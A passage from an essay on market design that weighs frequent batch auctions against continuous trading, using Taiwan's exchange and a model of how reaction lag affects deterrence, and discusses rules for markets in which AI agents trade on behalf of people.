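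If a seller is still offering shares at £10 when news makes them worth £10.01, the fastest trader no longer gets them for £10, because the fast traders have to bid against each other in the auction, which pushes the price towards £10.01. The seller can also cancel the offer before the auction. If it is 100 microseconds slower than its rivals, it will be too late only when the news comes in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which is 0.1% of the time.

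A person who needs 213 milliseconds to react can't respond to news within a 100-millisecond batch. Batches would have to last about 2.1 seconds to give that person enough time to react to 90% of news. Short batches can still protect a slow person if several fast traders compete with each other.

The main drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Taiwan's stock exchange used them until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews research showing that liquidity and price efficiency then improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while price efficiency barely changed for large ones. But faster traders captured more of the gains, and some slower traders, individual investors in smaller companies, lost more.

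Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and spreads fell after Taiwan switched to continuous trading. The firm profits from continuous trading, though the independent research also found better liquidity. By 2014, Taiwan had shortened its auction interval from 25 seconds to 5, which is still fifty times the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest, so its experience is a poor guide to how such frequent auctions would perform.

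European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading. According to Aldridge, regulators found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were tied to prices set elsewhere. Such auctions can protect traders from speed races, but they depend on continuous markets to find the price.

### When slowing both sides weakens deterrence

A delay helps the slow side only if it can use the extra time. If a rule delays everyone's actions by D, the fast side's breach takes effect later, but so does the slow side's response. When the slow side notices a breach only after it takes effect, the time the fast side has to profit grows from τ_S to τ_S + D. The fast side then cooperates only if

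r_F(τ_S + D) < ln(1 + π/(kg)).

At k = 1,000, the lag limit given earlier is 5.5 days, so a slow side that responds in five days can still deter a breach. Delaying both sides by one day raises its lag to six days, and deterrence fails. If the slow side instead sees each action a day before it takes effect, its lag falls to four days. With five days' notice, it can cancel a breach before losing anything. These results extend the reaction-lag condition and have not been published.

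Friedman and Oprea's experiment points the same way, since pairs of people cooperated much less when both had to wait before responding.

Slowing both sides can still help if it reduces what the fast side can take by more than it weakens the slow side's response. Limiting every customer to one refund claim a day, for example, stops an agent from filing a thousand. Last look and the flash-crash halt helped slower traders in a different way, by letting them check prices or place new orders while trades waited.

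A pause that stops people from acting can leave them worse off. Taiwan's stock exchange recently shortened its cooling-off periods after investors complained that they couldn't adjust their holdings during a sell-off, as TaiwanPlus' *Taiwan Stock Exchange Eases Trading Rules To Boost Liquidity* reports. Analysts warned that prices could now swing more. Even with advance notice, a person can't check 10,000 pending actions in a day, so a veto window needs a cap on how many actions an agent can have waiting.

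### Rules for markets of AI agents

*Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment* (Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić, 2026) argues that making AI agents behave well in a market also requires changing what the market's rules reward. In a market that processes orders one at a time, an agent can learn to race to trade at outdated prices even if nothing is wrong with its goals. Batch auctions remove much of the reward for racing. The paper recommends describing a market's rules mathematically so that designers can check which behaviour the rules allow. It doesn't test any particular rule with agents.

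Some designers want to use the agents' speed. *Agent Exchange* (2025) proposes a platform that uses agents' millisecond decisions to run auctions in real time and to switch between auctions and direct assignment as conditions change. A person would need their own agent to compete there.

Batching could also help the slow sellers in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, where customers' agents usually took the first proposal they received. The platform could hold all proposals for an hour and then show them together. The strongest models could compare offers that arrived together, so a shopkeeper who answered within the hour might have a fair chance. Someone looking for a restaurant tonight may not want to wait, and a customer's agent could avoid the delay by dealing with a seller directly. Like a platform's control over how often sellers change prices, the rule would depend on an operator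 that doesn't profit from its own speed.
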